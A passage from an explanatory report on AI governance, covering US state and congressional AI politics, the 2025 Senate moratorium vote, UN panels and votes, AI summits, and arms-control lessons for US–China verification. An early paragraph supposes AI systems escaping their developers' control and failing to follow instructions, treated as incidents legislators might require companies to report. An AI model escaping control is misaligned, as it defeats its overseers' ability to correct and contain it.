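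The bill clearly covers the hospital death. It doesn't cover the escape, although the legislator concerned with future risks may consider that the most important of the three. It covers the hiring program only if lost wages count as damage, which the text doesn't specify.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle for this reason. People who have never compared their reasons don't know which cases their agreement covers, so a new case may end it suddenly. A hasty agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better policy.

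In Sunstein's account, judges compare a hard case with cases on which they already agree before they turn to general principles. Regulators and legislators could do the same. If the agency counts a factory's lost income after a cyberattack as damage, it has a reason to count lost wages too, and doesn't need a theory of fairness. A legislator who accepts that airlines should report near misses has a similar reason to accept that AI companies should report escapes. She may still find a relevant difference, such as the value of a company's secrets, but the dispute is then about that difference rather than whether AI will end the world.

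If the comparison fails, the duty to report deaths and injuries still stands. The reports might also narrow the factual disagreement by showing how often systems fail to follow their instructions.

This reply works best when the hard cases are marginal. For someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, a law that doesn't cover AI escapes may miss its purpose, since the first incident that kills people could come too late to serve as a warning. Legislators in that position do better to discuss the likely hard cases before they vote. They might agree to cover escapes in exchange for covering discrimination, though each addition makes it harder to keep the free-market vote.

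In related advice, Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on concrete measures. They argue that a certification scheme with named safety tests would be a real agreement, while a statement that developers should act responsibly would only hide the disagreement.

### What American voters want

The United States is a good place to test these ideas because its parties are deeply divided and it is home to many of the leading AI companies. Majorities in both parties say they want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while only 12 per cent wanted less.

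Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have reported similar results. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covered 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a national survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
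|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| High risk that AI will cause human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI will increase inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |
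| Oppose more data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | 32 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

Democrats are more worried on every question, but the gap varies a good deal and is widest on inequality and data centres, which touch on older arguments about wealth and the environment. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to prioritise human control of AI, worker protection and innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats more about environmental harm.

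Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In Labow's figures, 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. Navigator Research also found that 56 per cent of independents support regulation, a smaller share than among supporters of either party. Opinion on AI therefore doesn't divide simply along left-right lines, and people may not yet oppose a proposal merely because of who made it.

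However, people who want "more regulation" agree on a principle, and Sunstein says that kind of agreement leaves the hard work undone. A parent who wants chatbots to stop flirting with children and an engineer who wants limits on the training of large models would both say they want more regulation. Most voters also care less about AI than about inflation and the economy, according to Navigator Research, so a politician who ignores their views on AI may not lose many votes.

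### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025, the Senate voted on the much narrower question of whether to discourage states from regulating AI. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's budget bill, then changed it so that states that did not comply would lose federal subsidies, including money for broadband. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that supporters feared a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

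The opposition was broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by the Democrats who fought the measure, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents. More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter against the measure, according to the news site StateScoop.

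These people opposed the moratorium for different reasons. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, defended the right of states to make their own laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children and musicians, whose voices AI can copy. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida who says a chatbot pushed her son to kill himself, argued that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity. They could all support Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment without agreeing on what a state AI law should contain.

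Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium, nearly split this coalition by meeting some of its members' concerns. He offered Blackburn a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for Tennessee's law on artists' voices. Critics pointed out that states could still have lost the power to enforce any of those laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium.

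The result therefore makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and an opponent of the moratorium said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The senators also agreed only to stop the moratorium. If they had tried to write a national AI law together, they would have had to choose between their different reasons for opposing it much sooner.

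### Orders, state laws and a voluntary accord

In December 2025, Trump tried to restrain state AI regulation without Congress. His executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them, as far as federal law allows. It also directs two other agencies to consider whether existing federal powers could override state rules on AI disclosures and on the content of models' answers.

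Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child-safety exception repeats part of Cruz's offer to Blackburn. But it applies only to the draft bill, so it doesn't stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law.

An order of this kind can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, the head of a privacy group, who argues that the president has no authority to do so. The order may have had some effect anyway. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people. Butler's group says the new version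 lacks many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the lawsuits played a part but doesn't prove it.

Other states went ahead with AI laws. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic risks, so they would not cover a biased hiring program. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. When separate laws address present harms and future risks, their supporters don't need to share a theory of AI's dangers or even belong to the same coalition.

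Democrats control all three of those states, but Republicans govern Texas. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Texas's laws will help set the standard for companies, along with those of California, New York, Colorado and Illinois.

Congress did much less. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

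On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The signatories disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while the leaders of some of these companies have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The accord is therefore a fairly clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement. It is more specific than a promise to act responsibly, but there are few consequences for anyone who later ignores it. Most voters also say they want something different. In the Georgia poll, which began eight days after the signing, nearly seven in ten likely voters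 preferred more government regulation to companies regulating themselves.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The party also gained six governorships, bringing its total to 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's safety.

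Democrats will control congressional investigations when the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to National Law Review, House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed mandatory incident reports, independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards.

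But Democrats can't make these proposals law alone. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, adds that Trump's existing orders stay in force regardless of the election result. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because it could push Congress towards lighter rules that address the main concerns.

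One bill shows how a hard case can strain an agreement. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

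After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that states could keep stricter rules. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require them to report it in three. Under the original approach, the national rule would replace the state's. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

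Both versions allow national rules on incidents, so the dispute is mostly about what those rules are for. People who want a single national market have good reason to override stricter state laws, which those who want the most protection have good reason to keep. Obernolte and Trahan could set that question aside in June, but the election gave Democrats the power to press it.

The two parties have continued to cooperate elsewhere. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, will help write bills and respond when AI systems fail. The House leaders of both parties also support tighter limits on chip exports.

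### Party, faction or lobby

The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed because Republican governors, and then Senator Blackburn, opposed it, not because the two parties were divided. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so they could have kept the provision without any Democratic votes. The party wants both fewer regulations and stronger states, but it had to choose between them here, and the White House and those governors chose differently.

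Lobbying doesn't explain that vote either. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers also supported it. But the companies were asking Congress to act, which is harder than persuading it to do nothing. In 2026, inaction at the national level left them with no new federal duties, though they were still subject to state laws.

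Lobbying may also explain why some of the measures that went ahead, such as the voluntary accord and Colorado's new law, were mild. The evidence is thin, however. To separate the effect of lobbying from that of Trump's own dislike of regulation, researchers would have to compare many bills, including ones that companies opposed equally hard but failed to stop. The industry is also divided, since some of its leaders have asked for stricter rules.

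Party division is likely to matter more from 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who can veto its bills. But National Law Review reports that Democrats also disagree among themselves over whether to license AI companies, give them bank-style charters, tax them or make them liable for harm. Some incoming committee leaders have also resisted a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

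Divisions within the parties therefore best explain why the moratorium was defeated. A strong federal law is unlikely before 2029, and the best explanation is that the parties disagree with each other and a national law now needs supporters from both. States controlled by one party can pass laws without the other. National Law Review considers bills on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass, and members of each party already have their own reasons to support them.

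## Have rich and poor countries agreed on how to govern AI?

Rich and poor countries have agreed on broad principles for AI and have set up two United Nations bodies to study and discuss it, but they have not agreed on binding global rules. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without any of its 193 members asking for a vote. In November 2026, 57 countries voted against a Russian draft about the new bodies. They objected partly to its contents and partly to how Russia had handled it, so agreement has weakened less than it would appear from the vote count.

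### The countries left out

Poorer countries turned to the UN partly because they had little role in earlier agreements. In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General found that 118 member states, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*.

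Only seven countries had taken part in all of the initiatives, and 68 had joined some. The figure of seven means little, because one initiative was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, but the advisory body did not count regional initiatives, and a country that signs a declaration may have had no influence on its wording.

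The advisory body proposed seven new mechanisms, including a fund, a data framework and an AI office within the UN. Governments have since argued most about two of the seven, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

### Five decisions

| Date | What the text did | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Set out principles for safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote |
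| July 2024 | Called for help to build up poorer countries' AI capacity | China | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Created the scientific panel and the dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointed the panel's 40 members | UN Secretary-General | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Expressed support for the panel and dialogue, with a stress on development | Russia | Approved in committee, 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

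The American resolution of March 2024 promoted AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and respects human rights from design to use. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) says it was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI and had the backing of more than 120 countries. China was among them, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. The Chinese resolution in July emphasised equality and mutual benefit, and asked the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the Chinese resolution had 140 supporters.

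Neither resolution required governments or companies to do anything. In Sunstein's terms, governments had agreed on abstract principles and put off specific questions. An American official could read "trustworthy" as a warning about Chinese surveillance, and a Chinese official could read "equality" as a complaint about American chip controls.

The five results do not show a clear trend, because governments were voting on different things. The 2024 resolutions stated principles, the February 2026 vote concerned a list of people, and the November draft came from a country at war with one of its neighbours. Voting habits at the UN had also changed. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved in its November 2026 session. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance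 draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States even opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran.

In November 2025, the same committee approved a text on digital technology for development by 174 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). In February 2026, only one other country voted with the United States against the scientific panel's members. The United States therefore already opposed UN work on AI, but Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia did not join it until November 2026.

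### How consensus weakened the 2025 resolution

The Assembly adopts a text by consensus when no member asks for a vote. Any country can ask for one, so negotiators who want consensus have to satisfy even the most reluctant government. If each of the 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 14 per cent. In practice, governments follow allies and regional groups, which improves the odds, but negotiators usually still have to remove whatever offends the last few.

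The drafts of the August 2025 resolution show this happening. The third revision provided for a later General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* says was contentious in the talks. The fourth replaced that provision with a declaration of "common understandings", to be negotiated by governments. In the adopted version, the results of the dialogue only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on technology from 2024.

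On 17 July 2025, the Costa Rican diplomat Chan Valverde, who led the talks with a Spanish colleague, sent governments the fourth revision under a "silence procedure" (Chan Valverde, 2025). This meant the text would count as agreed unless somebody objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted the resolution only on 26 August, after the text was weakened further, so at least one government probably objected.

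Denmark, speaking for the European Union, still welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remained relevant to fast-moving technology. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, also supported the text, but warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to give up its core demands. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

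But consensus can hide serious opposition. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, but less than six months later it told the Assembly that the two bodies the resolution created were a significant overreach. Members had also agreed that the UN Secretariat would support both bodies "within existing resources". This avoided an argument about money but left the poorest countries without a guaranteed way to pay for taking part.

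### How the Panel is chosen

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a report every year. They do not carry out inspections or write regulations, and their work does not cover military AI.

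More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 candidates to the Assembly. Most are AI experts, but some come from other disciplines, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic, an American newspaper. The members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, for three years from 12 February 2026.

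The General Assembly would probably have appointed the members of its AI panel without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a result of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 countries did not take part, so about 61 per cent of the Assembly's members voted in favour.

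Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly was voting on the whole list. That arrangement stops governments from blocking each other's candidates one by one, but it also means that a government with a reasonable doubt about one member can't express it in the vote without withholding support from all forty.

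The United Kingdom asked members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Publishing them would help with the problem Ukraine raised, since readers could check whether a member's employer had influenced a finding. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran urged that developing countries be heard. If the Panel tries to satisfy every request, its reports may become too broad to settle any particular question.

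### The American objection

The United States opposed the Panel, and its representative argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also objected that the process for choosing the Panel was not transparent. According to The Republic, she said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

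The complaint about authority makes more sense as a prediction about where the Panel could lead than as an objection to the Panel now, which only summarises research. The UN's climate panel also only assesses research, but governments have relied on its findings when negotiating treaties. A government that expects to reject any AI treaty therefore has a reason to oppose the first step towards one.

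The complaint about authoritarian influence is stronger, because every member of the Assembly has one vote, whether or not it holds free elections. But if the United States withdraws from the debate over how the Panel works, China and Russia will have more say in it.

American and Chinese positions were no closer in September 2026, when the Security Council discussed AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI and opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States has the most to lose from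 international limits because it leads in AI, and if they slowed it down, China would gain the most as its closest rival. The two governments also talk directly, outside the UN.

### Two scientific reports

Governments already had an international scientific assessment of AI when they created the Panel. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union supported what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and around 100 experts contribute to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

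The Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how developers can reduce the danger. The Panel's subject is much wider and includes AI's benefits and its effects on development. The Safety Report can go further into technical questions, such as how to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. It also doesn't need the Assembly to approve its authors. But it began with a small group of countries, and a health minister in Malawi may find little in it about how AI could help her clinics.

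The Panel has a stronger claim than the Safety Report to represent the world, and poorer governments may find it harder to dismiss its findings as the concerns of rich ones. Its weakness is that it has worked quickly despite having far more ground to cover. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the Assembly appointed its members.

Two reports could be useful if they reach the same conclusions from different starting points, but they could also let governments choose the one they prefer. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that it matters most to agree on where the danger begins. A shared estimate of which capabilities make a system dangerous would therefore help negotiators more than another list of possible harms.

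### The first Global Dialogue

The August 2025 resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, including the 118 countries that earlier initiatives had missed, and companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part.

Its main product was a summary written by the co-chairs. Delegates did not negotiate the text, which spared them weeks of argument over wording but also means that no government is committed to it. Countries have no agreed interpretation of it either, and within months some accused Russia of quoting the summary selectively in its own draft.

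Supporters of the Dialogue can fairly reply that governments need somewhere to talk before they can agree. Regular meetings also create some of the repeated dealings that make cooperation easier, although the Dialogue includes no promises to check. Poorer countries may also struggle to attend. When Zambia abstained in November 2026, it pointed out that nobody had secured funding for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

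### What poorer countries asked for

Throughout these negotiations, developing countries have asked for a share in making the rules and for help in using the technology. In August 2025, Iraq asked on behalf of the Group of 77 for "full inclusion" in AI governance, strong support for capacity-building, and respect for sovereignty. Speaking for the group in February 2026, Uruguay repeated the demand for inclusion and said that well-governed AI could improve education, health and public services. In November, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as in governing it.

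These requests are more about access than restraint, as one would expect from countries with few data centres and publics that are more hopeful about AI. But poorer countries also care about safety: they supported the March 2024 resolution, and countries that rely on imported systems have good reason to want them tested.

Money and technology are harder to negotiate than representation. A rich country gives up little by letting Zambia speak at a meeting, but promising to hand over chips or models would affect its companies and its security policy. A text that asks for both is therefore likely to lose the support of some rich countries that would have accepted representation alone.

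### The Russian draft

Russia's draft of November 2026 combined them. Its title expressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and its 13 paragraphs affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. They also called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The draft warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*.

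Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that some countries opposed the draft because it gave priority to helping developing countries and expressed concern about monopoly. The opponents gave different reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun.
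- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.

The 2025 compromise helps explain the European objection. After long argument, governments had agreed that the Dialogue's results would feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, which was probably the separate process that Ireland mentioned. A new resolution that picked out some of those results in advance would have reopened that agreement. Russia denied that it was creating a parallel process. Chumakov said his delegation had already removed the most disputed passages, after complaints about a parallel process, selective quotation and too much emphasis on open-source technology.

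Both accounts may be partly true. The European Union had supported the Panel in August 2025 and February 2026, so it did not oppose the bodies the draft claimed to support. But governments often find procedural reasons to oppose a text whose substance they dislike, and technology transfer has divided rich and poor countries at the UN for decades. Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too. Many of the countries that voted no have imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and would have been reluctant to give it a diplomatic success on any subject. A similar text from Brazil or Kenya would be a fairer test of how much rich and poor countries disagree about AI.

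The supporters included Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Mexico also voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue.

Accounts of the vote differ on how many countries abstained. Russian reports, most of which rely on the same Russian officials, give 42. EconoTimes gives 47 and cites the UN's press release. The total number of countries taking part would be 183 with 47 abstentions and 178 with 42. EconoTimes reports totals of 184 and 183 for two other texts from the same session, so 47 is more likely. However, it also gives 47 abstentions for a trade text, so somebody may have copied the number by mistake. The draft passed either way, because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

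The Russian resolution on AI passed only in committee, on 24 November according to Russia's UN mission, quoted in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It becomes a General Assembly resolution only if the full Assembly adopts it, and the Assembly was due to consider it in December. The same 193 countries vote in both places, so a very different result would be surprising.

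### What a majority of states means

Each member of the General Assembly has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. This gives poorer countries more influence at the UN than in almost any other international body. The Group of 77 now has about 134 members, enough to win any vote if they all vote together, including votes on matters such as peace or the UN budget, which require a two-thirds majority under the UN Charter.

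The group's members split in the November 2026 vote. Only 79 countries supported the draft, so at least 55 members opposed it, abstained or stayed away. Paraguay voted against it and Zambia abstained. Describing the vote as the Global South against the West therefore leaves out a large part of the South.

How much support the draft had also depends on whether one counts votes, people or computing power. It won 58 per cent of the vote, excluding abstentions. China and India, which both supported it, together have over a third of the world's people. But the United States, which opposed it, has far more AI computing power than any other country. A resolution that the Assembly passes over American opposition can express what most governments want, but it doesn't bind the United States, whose companies would have to change what they do.

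Majority rule also gives the winning side less reason to compromise. In November 2024, for example, the Second Committee approved a text on international trade by 129 votes to 2, with 47 abstentions (United Nations, *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*). Under consensus, the sponsors would have had to win over the two opponents, Israel and the United States, or give up the text. Voting produces clearer texts than consensus does, but the losers can ignore them, while nearly everyone can accept the weaker texts that consensus produces. The Assembly cannot enforce either kind on its members, so the case for consensus is stronger there than in a parliament.

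### Military AI divides countries differently

Countries have not split by wealth in votes on military AI. In November 2024, another Assembly committee approved a text on the military uses of AI by 165 votes to 2. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists the two opponents as Russia and North Korea. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against a similar resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation saw a risk of centralised global control over a critical technology.

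In late 2025, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9. The United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The vote divided the countries with nuclear weapons from most of the others, rich and poor. Even bitter rivals can evidently share an interest in avoiding limits on themselves.

### The summits

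The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park are smaller and less formal than the UN. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and company executives attend alongside ministers. Bletchley focused on the dangers of advanced AI. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts had widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment and public benefit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

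India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration did not create any system for governing AI, so the United States could endorse it even though the head of its delegation told the same meeting that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

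The summits can act quickly with whoever is willing. The first one led to the Safety Report, years before the UN had a panel. They also include the companies that build the systems, which have no vote in the General Assembly. But no permanent organisation checks whether the previous year's promises were kept, and each host can change the agenda. The New Delhi summit included many more countries than the one at Bletchley, but left less time for the dangers that had prompted the first summit. An agenda can attract poorer countries without neglecting safety, but the organisers have not yet found a way to give both the same weight.

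### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed a more permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and 29 countries signed up when it was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Mills, it is meant to coordinate policy and build capacity, particularly in the Global South. China has also offered developing countries training and technical resources. In October 2026, China published the "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for more open-source cooperation and a greater say for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

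A new organisation backed by a major AI power appeals to poorer governments for practical reasons. It might offer them engineers, courses and models in local languages, whereas the UN offers a seat at a dialogue with no secure budget. The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models also gave governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

However, 29 countries are 15 per cent of the UN's members, and the organisation cannot coordinate global policy without the United States. Members may also replace one dependence with another. If China hosts the organisation, supplies most of its technology and pays most of its costs, it will have the kind of position Farrell and Newman warned about, and could use it to reward friends. Openly released models would reduce that risk. The organisation would be more convincing as a shared institution if the other members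 could outvote China on its budget and leadership.

### A declaration without the leaders

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that wanted stricter rules than any text the Assembly had adopted. Mills reports that their declaration at the UN called for compulsory testing of the most advanced systems before release. It also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

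Mills argues that such a body would have little practical effect without them. This is true of inspections, because inspectors would need access to laboratories in California or Hangzhou. But a country can require testing as a condition of selling a product to its own hospitals, banks and public services. Twenty-two countries could agree on a common test without waiting for a United Nations vote. Together they would be a larger market than any one of them, and a developer might prefer one test to 22 separate ones.

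## Can rival powers make agreements without trusting each other?

The United States and China both refused to sign the September 2026 declaration on compulsory testing, but in the same month they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government trusts the other much. Rivals can still reach an agreement if each fears what would happen without one, can find out when the other breaks it, and can respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

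### How much checking is enough

The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier assumed that each side always saw what the other had just done. Suppose instead that a side has only a probability *q* of noticing a secret breach, and that *w* is still the probability of another round. A cheat gains one point now, by getting 4 instead of 3. If the other side notices, the cheat gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round, and it can expect *w* / (1 − *w*) of those. Cheating doesn't pay when

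*q* × *w* / (1 − *w*) > 1

| Chance of another round | Later rounds to expect | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 67% |

Inspectors who missed 85 per cent of breaches could therefore still deter cheating between countries that expected nine more rounds. Shared fear of a race also helps. If a race were worth only 1 point to each side instead of 2, a cheat who was caught would lose twice as much, so half the chance of detection would be enough. But once a race looks worse than being left behind, the threat to respond by racing is no longer believable.

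AI could change this calculation if one side's lead left its rival unable to retaliate. Inspectors would then have to discover the breach before the violator benefited from it, which for a large training run might mean within weeks.

### A treaty between enemies

In the early 1980s, Soviet SS-20 missiles could hit any capital in Western Europe, and American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Leaders on both sides would have had little time to tell an attack from a false alarm. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and it did not bind China.

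Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts how Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Their talks in Reykjavik the next year broke down over American plans for missile defence, but they signed a nuclear arms treaty 14 months later.

The two sides first exchanged lists of their missiles and the sites that held them. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. They could also demand to see a listed site, and their hosts had to get them there within nine hours. For 13 years, each side also kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors there measured outgoing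 loads and could X-ray some of them to tell the two apart.

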